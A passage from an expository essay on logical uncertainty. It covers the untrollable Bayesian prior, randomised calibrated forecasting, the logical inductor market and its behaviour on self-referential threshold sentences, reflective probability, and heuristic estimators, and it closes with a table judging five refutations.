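- the probabilities of a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1;
- the listener trusts the speaker, which means being certain of s on the supposition that the speaker asserts s;
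- the listener has rich hypotheses, which means giving a positive probability to every list of statements that a program could produce.

The second condition, which Demski calls minimal consistency, is even weaker than propositional coherence. Under the third, the speaker may select the evidence but may not lie. According to Demski's proof sketch, no Bayesian listener can satisfy all four conditions.

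Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of PA in the order in which some program finds them. By the condition of rich hypotheses, the listener initially gives this exact recital a positive probability, say one in a million. Each statement rules out the hypotheses that contradict it, so any hypothesis that departs from the recital is eventually refuted. After enough statements, the remaining hypotheses, including the recital, are ones that had a total initial probability of, say, 1.5 in a million. The listener then gives the recital a probability of 2/3.

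At this point, for each theorem, the listener assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the speaker stating it at its appointed time. Since the listener trusts the speaker, it must also assign a probability of at least 2/3 to the theorem itself, even if the theorem's turn won't come for a trillion years.

Minimal consistency then keeps every refutable sentence at 1/3 or below, since its negation is a theorem. But no program can keep all theorems above 1/2 and all refutable sentences below 1/2, as the diagonal sentence used earlier against computable coherence shows.

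The difficulty arises when the listener infers "s is true" from "the speaker will say s". A simple hypothesis about what the speaker will say then implies an opinion about every theorem at once, and no program can have consistent opinions of that kind. This holds even if the speaker recites so slowly and regularly that the listener can easily predict each statement.

Eisenstat's prior is computable to any accuracy, consistent and trusting, so it cannot also have rich hypotheses. At every step of any infinite recital, there is at least a fixed chance that the next sentence will be a different one, so the recital has probability 0. A designer who wants the listener to recognise such recitals has to give up something else. The listener could doubt a theorem until hearing it, even while predicting that the speaker will assert it, or its probabilities for a sentence and its negation could sometimes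 add up to more than 1 while it is still computing.

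## How a predictor can withstand diagonal sentences

No deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated when the weather may depend on the forecast. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treated forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of weather and the forecaster picks a method. A forecaster who may randomize can win this game by eventually bringing the forecasts as close as desired to the corresponding shares of rainy days.

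### Randomised forecasts

A simple method of this kind uses only 50 forecasts: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. Each forecast covers the values within 0.01 of it, so 0.49 covers 0.48 to 0.50, and 0.51 covers 0.50 to 0.52. The forecaster records how often it rained after each forecast and does the following every day.

1. If the share of rainy days after some forecast lies within that forecast's range, or if there is a forecast not yet tried, announce it.
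2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that it rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. There is always such a pair, because the share after 0.01 can only be too high and the share after 0.99 can only be too low.
3. Toss a weighted coin to choose between the two.

Suppose the pair is 0.49 and 0.51, whose ranges meet at 0.50. Let a be the number of rainy days forecast at 0.49 minus half of all days forecast at 0.49, and let b be half of all days forecast at 0.51 minus the number of those that were rainy. The forecaster announces 0.49 with probability b/(a + b) and 0.51 with probability a/(a + b). Rain increases a by 1/2 if the forecast was 0.49 and decreases b by 1/2 if it was 0.51. A dry day has the opposite effect. In both cases a² + b² grows by 1/4 on average, because the terms containing a and b cancel.

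For other pairs the average growth is at most 1. So after T days, the squares of all the excesses add up to at most T on average, and a single excess is typically no larger than √T. After a million days, √T is 1,000 days, or a thousandth of the total. These bounds hold even if the opponent chooses each day's weather after seeing all earlier forecasts, provided the choice comes before that day's coin toss.

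A threshold sentence about the announced number violates that condition. The sentence is true if the forecaster announces 0.49 and false if it announces 0.51, even if the number was chosen by a coin flip. Every such sentence with a forecast of 0.49 is therefore true, and the forecast is off by 0.51.

The record looks quite different if we pool the two forecasts. When a forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, half of the sentences are true, and both forecasts are within 0.01 of that share. The difference between them is too small to matter to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

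Pooling does not make the forecasts more accurate, however. Foster and Hart (2023) use a standard split of the average squared error into two parts, K and R. K measures how far each forecast is from the share of rainy days among the days that received it, and R measures how mixed those days were. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% has K = 0 and R = 0. One who always forecasts 50% is also perfectly calibrated, with K = 0, but has R = 0.25.

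For the forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 on threshold sentences, K is 0.2601 and R is 0, because the sentences in each group are either all true or all false. If the two forecasts are pooled into one group, the gap is tiny and R is 0.25, because half the sentences are true. The forecaster now looks calibrated but uninformative, although the squared error on each sentence is still 0.2601.

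### Why the critic needs a sharp cut-off

The critic's sentence has to be true if the predictor outputs 0.4999 and false if it outputs 0.5001. Suppose the critic instead reads the output with an instrument that is off by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, and makes the sentence true if the reading is below 0.8. The sentence is then certain to be true if the output x is below 0.79 and certain to be false if x is above 0.81. In between, its chance of being true is (0.81 − x)/0.02. This chance equals x when x is 0.81/1.02, or about 0.794, so a predictor that outputs that value gives exactly the right probability.

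With a better instrument, whose errors are at most 0.001, the right output is about 0.7994. A right output exists as long as there is some error, however small, and it approaches 0.8 as the error shrinks. Oakes's rule for the weather defeated every forecast only because it jumped at 1/2.

A designer can therefore add random noise to the predictor's output, or keep the predictor deterministic and judge it only by tests that measure its output with limited precision. Logical induction uses the second approach.

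### A market in sentences

A logical inductor treats each sentence as a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Its probability for a sentence on day n is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share that day. A second program, the deductive process, outputs theorems. On day n it might output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that produces an order for each day n in time polynomial in n. The order is a rule for how many shares to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that truth tables allow, given the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if the lowest of these valuations never falls below some fixed amount while the highest grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor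 as a market that no such trader exploits.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the process publishes the theorem, and gains 50 cents a day afterwards. A trader can also profit from undecidable sentences. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. After the process publishes "φ or ψ", they are worth at least $10 in every assignment that remains possible.

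The size of a trader's order must also depend *continuously* on the prices, so that a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. This is the restriction that matters for threshold sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues let traders build their rules from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1.

Without this restriction, a trader could profit at every possible price for a threshold sentence λ with cut-off 1/2. The trader would buy a share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The shares bought would all pay $1, and the shares sold would all pay nothing.

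A continuous version of this trader might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and vary its order linearly in between, so that it does nothing at 50 cents. If a second trader always buys a fifth of a share, the two orders cancel at 50.2 cents, where the first trader sells a fifth of a share. Since 50.2 cents is not below 50 cents, λ is false. The first trader gains about 10 cents and the second loses the same amount.

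### Finding the prices

With many sentences, an order for one share may depend on the prices of all the others, and balancing the orders takes a theorem from topology. The argument uses a function that adds to each price in a list the number of shares the traders together would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number they would sell. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to dollars is odd, but the function is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

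At those prices, the orders for each share cancel, unless the traders want to buy at $1 or sell at $0. Nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1, or by selling one for $0. So the traders as a group gain nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the joint gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The joint gain over all days is then less than $1.

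To deal with every trader at once, the algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders and lets the first n take part on day n. It runs trader k with every whole-dollar budget b, which caps the trader's losses at b dollars, then multiplies the orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds them up into one combined trader. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. But the combined trader gains less than $1, so none of them can.

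### The theorem on threshold sentences

Fix a fraction p between 0 and 1, and let λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, … be the threshold sentences with cut-off p, so that λₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(λₙ) is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price Pₙ(λₙ) converges to p. Their proof uses a general theorem about combinations of sentences, but we can also explain the result directly by describing the traders who enforce it.

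Suppose the price were below p − 0.01 on infinitely many days. Consider a trader who buys a full share of λₙ at any price below p − 0.01, buys nothing at p or above, and reduces the order linearly as the price rises between the two. The trader buys only when the price is below p, so λₙ is true and the share will be worth $1 once a proof appears. The trader waits for earlier shares to pay out before buying more, and so never holds more than one unproved share or risks more than $1. Each share earns more than 1 − p, and there are always more chances to buy. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which is impossible.

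If the price were above p + 0.01 on infinitely many days, another trader could sell shares of λₙ at prices above p and keep the money, because λₙ is false on those days. The same argument works for any margin in place of 0.01, so the price converges to p.

The margin can also shrink over time. A trader who uses a margin of 2⁻ⁿ on day n can still write down the order quickly and still earns more than 1 − p on each share. From some day on, the price of λₙ must therefore lie within 2⁻ⁿ of p.

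For p = 1/2, this is the answer that Garrabrant's self-reference test requires. The theorem also rules out the uniformly coherent predictor that outputs only 0 and 1 and is wrong about every threshold sentence, because a trader could sell false sentences to it for $1 each.

A logical inductor does not swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 when results arrive late, unlike the simple program that answers with the share of true sentences so far. The traders in the proof choose a side based on the price, not on earlier results, and a late result only delays their next purchase.

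If p is 0.8, the share of true sentences among λ₁, …, λₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, but it may drift away in between. The share converges to 80% on a selection of days so far apart that a program can compute each result before the next price is due. On those days, the price is just below 0.8 about four times out of five and at or just above it the rest of the time.

These results depend on a definition of calibration that uses soft edges. When we count how many sentences priced between 79 and 81 cents are true, a sentence priced just inside either limit counts only partly. A group with a sharp cutoff, such as all threshold sentences priced below 80 cents, would contain only true sentences.

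Traders also protect the inductor from an adversarial proof order. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The price must therefore converge, whatever the order in which a program publishes the theorems. Unlike with Eisenstat's prior, the limit may depend on that order.

### Error, information and speed

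The inductor is still wrong about each threshold sentence on the day the sentence refers to. With p = 0.8, its price ends up about 0.2 too low on the true ones and about 0.8 too high on the false ones. With p = 1/2, its squared error on these sentences approaches 1/4, the same error that a program that always prints 1/2 has from the start.

The prices also don't help traders tell the true sentences from the false ones. The exact price does determine whether λₙ is true, since λₙ is true if and only if the price is below p. But the price eventually differs from p by less than 2⁻ⁿ, and no continuous rule that a trader can write down in time turns this difference into unlimited profit.

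The inductor's probabilities about its own prices are limited in the same way. For p = 0.8, it becomes almost certain that the price of λₙ lies between 0.799 and 0.801, but its probability that the price is below 0.8 stays near 0.8. Someone with enough time can compute the price exactly and see whether it is below 0.8, and the inductor's price for λₙ eventually moves to 1 or 0.

There is also no general way to know how long a price takes to settle near its limit. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day from which the price stays within 1/8 of its limit. We could then approximate a coherent assignment to within 1/8 on every sentence by reading each price on its calculated day, but no program can compute such an approximation.

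Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that no program can calculate waiting times even if they need to be correct only for theorems. If one could, we could take any sentence and search in parallel for a proof of it and for a day on which its price is lower than a theorem's price could be by then. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price converges to a number below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always end, and we could decide which sentences are theorems.

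For the algorithm itself, we can estimate how many profitable trades the theorem on threshold sentences may allow before prices improve. The combined trader gains less than $1, and all its other members together lose at most $2. Trader k with a budget of b dollars can therefore gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the trader that enforces the lower bound for p = 1/2 is number 99 on the list and needs a budget of $1, the limit is about 4 × 10³⁰ dollars. At a profit of 50 cents per share, it could make more than 7 × 10³⁰ purchases before prices have to improve. Prices may improve much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it.

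Mercier and colleagues' complaint about convergence without a known rate therefore applies here too. Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they present their algorithm, like Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, as a theoretical ideal that might lead to usable methods. They also suspect that continuity generally resolves paradoxes of self-reference, and they mention other ways to achieve it. In one variant, traders never see the prices and instead draw a random truth value for each sentence, which is "true" with probability equal to the sentence's price. This reintroduces the coin tosses of Foster and Vohra.

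### An assignment that describes its own values

Three years before logical induction, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a different solution by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They started from Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. One traditional response is to call the liar sentence neither true nor false, which they found unsatisfying partly because such a language cannot express which sentences are undefined, and many ordinary statements may be among them. They showed that a language can still contain its own probability function, up to an arbitrarily small error.

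Add a new symbol Prob to the language of a theory, and let P be a coherent assignment of probabilities to all sentences of the larger language, including those that contain Prob. The reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

So if P(φ) is 0.437, P must assign probability 1 to "0.436 < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < 0.438", and likewise for every narrower range around 0.437. It follows, conversely, that if P assigns any positive probability to "a ≤ Prob(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

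*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which can be formalized as a sentence G that is equivalent to Prob(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

- If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3, and so certain of G. Then P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) is above 0.3, and so certain that G is false. Then P(G) would be 0.

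So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The principle requires P to assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for every other range around 0.3, but it does not require certainty about which side of 0.3 the value falls on. P assigns probability 0.3 to Prob(⌜G⌝) being below 0.3 and 0.7 to it being 0.3 or more, which is consistent with P(G) = 0.3.

The strict inequalities are essential. If the principle also covered the single value 0.3, P would have to be certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) is 0.3, and hence that G is false. In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors wrote that exact statements about P would be preferable but that the limitation seemed modest, since programmers do not rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

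The existence proof resembles the one for market prices. It maps each coherent P to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement the principle requires about the values of P. This set is nonempty because we can interpret Prob as P itself, and it contains every mixture of two of its members. Because the inequalities are strict, those that hold for P also hold for assignments close enough to P. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's from functions to set-valued maps, then gives a P that assigns probability 1 to the required statements about its own values.

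The first draft mistakenly stated the result only for sentences without Prob. A reader noticed that this version was trivial, since an assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies it. The proof already covered all sentences, so only the statement needed correcting.

This answer does not help a program that has to output a number. P is coherent, so no program can compute it, and the proof gives no method for approximating it. P also avoids error on G because the theory does not decide G, since Prob is a new symbol whose value no computation determines. A program cannot avoid error this way, because λₙ is about the output of a program that halts, so the theory decides it.

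### What exact self-knowledge would require

An assignment P that satisfies the reflection principle must violate Gaifman's condition. For every k, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Prob(⌜G⌝) differs from 0.3 by less than 1/k. Under Gaifman's condition, P would also assign probability 1 to the statement that this holds for all k. That statement implies that Prob(⌜G⌝) is exactly 0.3, which makes G false, so P(G) would be 0 instead of 0.3.

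P obeys the reflection principle, but it also cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that Prob is coherent and obeys the principle. Suppose it did. Then, by the two cases above with Prob in place of P, it would also assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) being exactly 0.3, and would again reject G.

Later philosophical work has confirmed how little exact self-knowledge is possible. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) studies axioms for a probability function that applies to sentences about itself. Its basic system contains most of the usual laws of probability and a rule that gives every theorem of the system probability 1. The paper shows that this system becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that anyone who is less than certain of a sentence is certain of being less than certain of it.

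They also reject an axiom that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial, which is that the probability of φ, given that this probability is exactly a, must be a. Let λ be equivalent to "λ has a probability below 1". If λ had probability 1, it would be false. So the probability of λ, given that λ has probability 1, is 0, although the axiom requires it to be 1. The axiom can avoid this clash only if the sentence "λ has probability 1" has probability 0. But that sentence is equivalent to "not λ", so λ would have probability 1. The system has now proved that λ has probability 1, so the sentence "λ has probability 1" must also have probability 1, which contradicts its having probability 0.

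A logical inductor's conditional probability for a diagonal sentence depends on how precisely the condition specifies the sentence's later price. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its price on some later day is below 50 cents. Conditional on that price being *exactly* 50 cents, the inductor's probability for the sentence is close to 0. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, the probability is about 1/2.

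Cieśliński and colleagues also examine a stronger system that includes a version of Gaifman's condition. This system is consistent, but for some property, it proves that each individual number has the property and also that some number lacks it. They regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the system without the condition. This agrees with the 2013 result, which also requires dropping the condition.

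*How to express self-referential probability* (2015) returns to the approach that Christiano and the others had found unsatisfying. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which paradoxical sentences can lack a truth value. Principles about knowing one's own probabilities are then stated in terms of what is *true* about those probabilities, which requires a truth predicate in the language. The principles stay exact, but they are no longer informative about the paradoxical sentences.

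Another weakness of the reflection principle is that it often permits several probabilities for the same sentence. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 post, discusses the opposite of a threshold sentence, "this sentence is probably true". Let τ be equivalent to Prob(⌜τ⌝) > 1/2. By the same reasoning as for G, if τ's probability is above 1/2 it must be 1, and if it is below 1/2 it must be 0. The principle permits 0, 1/2 and 1, and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

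This freedom causes a problem when an agent uses P to make decisions, as a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out. Let G now be the sentence with a cut-off of 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and option B pays 5. Option A has an expected payoff of 9, so it looks better. But suppose the agent is certain to choose B, and evaluates A by assuming that it chooses A.

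The principle then requires only that Prob give A a probability smaller than every positive fraction. It does not restrict how that probability is divided between cases where G is true and cases where G is false. If most of it goes to cases where G is true, A seems to pay less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it was certain it would. Another commenter, who had run into similar problems, explained why the obvious repair, requiring the principle to hold also on the supposition that the agent chooses A, fails. The agent would then find that A is not the best choice, which contradicts its having chosen A.

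## Judging whether a refutation shows a real flaw

Logical inductors withstand threshold sentences, but nobody can say how long their prices take to improve. Eisenstat's prior withstands an adversarial proof order, but updating it no longer detects hidden regularities. Whether such repairs are worth their drawbacks depends on what the refutations showed. A refutation may expose a mistake that would cause trouble even without a critic. But it may show only that the requirement was impossible to meet, or that a critic with a program's source code can always write a sentence the program gets wrong.

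### Five questions about a refutation

These questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. Could any computable predictor keep the promise?
2. Does the failure also occur on sentences, or orders of proofs, that nobody designed?
3. Does evaluating the sentence cost more than the predictor may spend?
4. Does the error persist on average, or only on single sentences?
5. What did the repair cost?

When no computable predictor can meet a requirement, failing to meet it is not a defect of any particular design. Designs can still differ in how far they fall short. On threshold sentences, a logical inductor's squared error approaches the unavoidable 1/4. The uniformly coherent predictor that outputs only 0 and 1 has a squared error of 1, and the impossibility proof accounts for only a quarter of that.

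A sentence designed to defeat a predictor may have natural counterparts. Putnam's construction, applied to Laplace's rule of succession, produces an alternating sequence, and many things alternate for reasons unrelated to Laplace's rule. So the sentence's origin matters less than whether the predictor gets it wrong for a reason that also applies to other cases.

We can fault a predictor for being certain of a wrong answer or for ignoring something it could check quickly, but not for missing an answer it had no time to compute. For example, it can't compute the 10^100th digit of pi in time, but it can quickly check that its probabilities for the ten possible digits add up to 1. At stage n, a predictor never has time to compute whether a threshold sentence about stage n is true.

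A programmer can fix a single wrong answer by writing the right one into the program. The average error over a long list of sentences matters more, and it depends on where the list comes from. Suppose a predictor's source code takes 1,000 bits and we write sentences by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance that a given stretch of 1,000 bits reproduces the code is 2^-1,000, so threshold sentences that contain the code would add almost nothing to the average error. But an opponent could supply a list made up entirely of such sentences.

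Foster and Vohra made calibration possible by letting the forecaster toss a coin to choose between forecasts such as 0.49 and 0.51, a difference that hardly matters to anyone who uses the forecast. When a repair changes so little, the refutation mostly shows that a requirement was slightly too strict. If every known repair means giving up something people wanted, two reasonable aims conflict.

### When self-reference arises without a critic

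Sentences whose truth depends on the predictor can turn up in ordinary use. Benya Fallenstein pointed to one source of them in a 2015 comment on Garrabrant's theorem about conditional probability. We surely want a predictor to estimate the results of computations that need more resources than it uses. But some of those computations run the predictor and use its output. If the predictor assigns probabilities to their results, we can ask it about the sentence "This sentence gets a probability below 1/2."

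A designer could try to exclude these sentences by accepting only questions that take less computation to answer than a run of the predictor. But then the predictor could compute the answers, and nobody would need its probabilities. The designer could instead try to filter out every sentence that depends on the predictor's output. No filter can catch them all, because infinitely many programs implement the same predictor and no general method detects when two programs compute the same function.

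Demski and Garrabrant describe how older theories avoided the issue. AIXI, an idealised agent, does reasonably well in every computable environment under some assumptions, but AIXI itself is uncomputable. It is always larger than the world it reasons about, so that world never contains a copy of it. A real program's world can contain a copy of it, since the computers around it may be at least as powerful and may be predicting what it will do.

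Suppose two programs each choose heads or tails. Program A wins if the choices match, and program B wins if they differ. If B has A's source code and enough time to run A's forecast of B's move, B plays heads exactly when A gives heads a probability below 1/2. "B plays heads" is then equivalent to a threshold sentence about A, although B's programmer only wanted to win the game. The dependence disappears if B has too little time to run A, so whether A faces such sentences depends on how its computing power compares with that of the programs around it.

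People usually react to forecasts gradually, with no sharp cut-off. If a published forecast that a bank will fail frightens some depositors, a slightly higher one frightens slightly more of them. The chance of failure then depends continuously on the forecast, so at least one forecast is exactly right. A sceptic can therefore accept that self-reference is common but deny that self-reference with a sharp cut-off is common. This objection is strong for crowds but weaker for programs, which routinely compare numbers exactly.

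### The adversary inside the theorem prover

Demski takes adversarial cases more seriously than most. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, he explains that the adversary is "only a personification of a bad proof-order in an agent's internal theorem-prover", and that an outside manipulator was never his main worry. An agent that searches for its own proofs must find them in some order, and a bad order will mislead it. The plain list of implications makes this more worrying, because it does damage without anyone having to study the prior first.

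The list may still seem peculiar, because it contains "x implies y" for every theorem y but leaves out y itself. A prover that finds y first comes to no harm, but mathematicians often prove the implication first. In 1976 Gary Miller proved that if an extended version of the Riemann hypothesis is true, a program can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time. Only in 2002 did Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena prove the conclusion without the hypothesis. A Bayesian that doubted such a test exists and updated on these theorems would have become less confident of the hypothesis in 1976, and in 2002 would have lost its reason for doing so.

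A fair order of announcements may not help either. Suppose each announcement is equally likely to halve or to double the odds of an undecidable sentence. After 100 announcements, there is about a 50% chance that the odds are more than 100 times higher or lower than at the start, and the swings keep growing with further announcements. Strict alternation between halving and doubling would keep the odds within a factor of two. So the odds can swing widely even if no adversary chooses the order, but only if new theorems keep having a large effect, which a good prior might prevent under a sensible order. When Demski wrote the post, nobody knew whether *any* order of proofs guarantees convergence for the priors he was studying.

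Eisenstat's repaired prior also updates by Bayes' theorem, and its probabilities converge, so Bayesian reasoning itself is not to blame, though some readers concluded that it was. One wrote that *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of this work, had helped convince them that a Bayesian approach to knowledge cannot work for an agent inside the world it reasons about. Another commenter on the presentation objected, more fairly, that the repaired prior still protects most sentences only weakly.

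### Completeness of heuristic estimators

Demski's adversary revealed a weakness in a design that looked sensible. A diagonal sentence can also show that a requirement was never sensible. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) give an example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They study how mathematicians estimate what they cannot prove, often by treating two events as independent until somebody points out a connection. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so x and x + 2 should both be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Known connections raise this by about 30%, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. The estimate implies that there are infinitely many twin primes.

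A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a sentence and a set of such arguments and outputs a probability, which further arguments may change. Nobody has yet built one that meets the paper's requirements. We might also want an estimator to be complete, meaning that for every true sentence, some set of arguments keeps the estimate above 0.9, whatever arguments anyone adds later.

No estimator can do this if its estimates for a sentence and its negation always add up to 1. Let G be equivalent to "no set of arguments permanently keeps the estimate for G above 0.9".

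- If G is false, some set of arguments keeps the estimate for G above 0.9. But "not G" is then true, so by completeness another set keeps the estimate for "not G" above 0.9. If we present both sets together, the two estimates add up to more than 1.8, which is impossible.
- If G is true, completeness supplies a set of arguments that keeps its estimate above 0.9. But G states that there is no such set.

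The paper applies its own, shorter proof to the weaker requirement that further arguments can always bring the estimate for a true sentence back towards 1. That proof has a gap, because it assumes that the estimates eventually settle. An estimator that always follows the longest argument meets the weaker requirement on every sentence, true or false, because someone can always produce a longer one. Such an estimator is useless, so the gap doesn't make completeness a better goal.

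Christiano and colleagues had rejected completeness before they came to the diagonal sentence, because they thought that on many complicated questions no amount of argument should make anyone confident. Elsewhere, their paper uses Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, as an example that does not mention the estimator. Exactly one of the 2ᵏ strings of k bits gives Omega's first k binary digits, and a program's chance of guessing it is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ.

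Instead of completeness, they ask for soundness, which requires that arguments never push the estimate for a true sentence irreversibly to 0. They know of no diagonal sentence that rules soundness out. They tried several self-referential sentences and found a consistent response to each. For some, the estimate would oscillate forever, and for others, the estimator's estimate of its own soundness would stay slightly below 1.

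They also found that selected arguments can mislead an estimator without any self-reference. Take the infinite sum of f(x)/x^(2/3), where f(x) is 1 or −1 and looks like the toss of a fair coin. If we reveal the values of f in order, the estimates almost surely converge to the sum. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so someone who chooses which terms to reveal can push the estimate as high as they like with positive terms, then bring it back down with negative ones. Even if we replace the sum with a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, selected arguments can make the estimate swing forever between values near −1 and values near 1.

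Letting two opponents take turns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is 0, and the sum is still almost surely finite. But the opponent who wants a high estimate can raise it more with each argument than the other can lower it, so the estimate rises without limit.

This failure depends on someone selecting the arguments, since revealing the terms in their natural order works. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it affects only poorly behaved quantities like these. They write that if selected arguments could cause the same failure for arbitrary quantities, the whole project would be in doubt.

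### Learning from paradoxes and from ordinary questions

Garrabrant uses paradoxes to specify how a predictor should behave. The self-reference test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* requires only the most accurate answer available. The post also suggests adding noise, changing the probabilities, and hiding the self-referential sentences among other kinds of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price converges to p, and they accordingly present this as desirable behaviour.

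Turning a paradox into a test lets us compare predictors even when none of them is right. But a program that always prints 1/2 passes the original test, so that test is informative only alongside others that the program fails, such as the Benford test.

Other researchers would rather learn from failures on ordinary questions. The best argument for this is that an ordinary failure often reveals a fact the method left out. For example, the reasoning that predicts infinitely many twin primes also predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among the numbers up to a million. In fact it has none. If the prediction were right, a search up to a million would still find no solutions about 5% of the time, but Christiano and colleagues explain the absence without appealing to chance. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one,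 and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Somebody who notices this can give it to an estimator as a new argument, whereas a threshold sentence contains no information about cubes or primes.

Small examples can also expose a bad method quickly. One simple estimator treats every part of a logic circuit as independent of the others. On a circuit with three random input bits, it estimates a 30/64 probability that the output is 1, but only two of the eight possible inputs produce a 1. The estimate is wrong because it doesn't account for an input that two parts of the circuit share.

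A more careful method tracks some covariances, which measure how quantities vary together, and sets the rest to 0. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. The covariance of X and Z is unknown, so the method sets it to 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. A square can't be negative, so a few lines of arithmetic show that the method is wrong.

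Logical inductors also have a weakness of this kind. Christiano and colleagues point out that a mathematician who sees the argument for the twin prime conjecture immediately becomes more confident that the conjecture is true. An inductor would give the argument weight only after similar arguments had led to good predictions.

### Verdicts on five cases

The table applies the questions to five refutations from this literature. For the Benford learner it assumes that Garrabrant's unproved guess is right.

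| Promise | Can any program keep it? | Failure nobody designed? | Too costly to evaluate? | Error on average? | Cost of the repair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computable coherence: a program that always halts is fully coherent | No | None that every program must share | Yes, on any budget | Infinitely many errors, frequency unknown | Coherence only in the limit, at an unknown rate | Impossible demand |
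| Benford learner: its answers on its own threshold sentences tend to 1/2 | Yes | None known | Yes, but 1/2 is a cheap answer | Probably | A far slower algorithm | Probably a real flaw |
| Bayesian updating on proofs: probabilities settle in every order | Yes | Yes, orders that put "x implies y" before y | No, extra computing power is no cure | Yes, endless swings on one sentence | Learning from hidden regularities | Real flaw |
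| Heuristic estimators: completeness | No | Yes, the digits of Omega | Yes, no amount of argument suffices | Yes, on Omega's later digits | Soundness instead of lasting confidence | Impossible demand |
| Logical inductors: accuracy on threshold sentences with cut-off 1/2 | No | No | Yes | Yes, but near the minimum of 1/4 | None needed | No flaw |

A critic could accept that computable coherence is impossible and still ask how often a program has to fail, which might matter more in practice. The short refutation guarantees infinitely many errors, but they may be rare, and a program could still get every digit of pi right.

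A special rule could make the Benford learner answer 1/2 on its own threshold sentences, but the rule would miss disguised versions of them. The failure may matter even if a program for recognising statistical patterns need not handle questions about itself. The suspected cause is a lagging record, which may mislead the learner wherever frequencies change faster than results come in.

The verdict on Bayesian updating is the most open to dispute, because it depends on the judgement that harmful orders are common enough to matter. If someone proved that a natural class of theorem provers always leads to convergence, they could fairly say that the refutation had excluded only bad provers. The examples from number theory and from random orders make such a result seem less likely, but they do not rule it out.

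Completeness is possible if it is required only for finite questions, such as whether a circuit outputs 1 on every input, because an argument can check every case. But for a circuit with 256 input bits this takes 2^256 steps, and Christiano and colleagues would call an estimator unreasonable if it had no shorter way to become confident. The diagonal sentence has no bearing on how short arguments about finite questions can be.

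One objection to logical inductors is that an enormous number of profitable trades may come before prices have to improve, so the guarantee of eventual improvement gives a user no information about any price they will ever see. The same objection applies to the inductor's prices for digits of pi, so it counts against the algorithm in general and not against its treatment of self-reference.

### What proofs can reach

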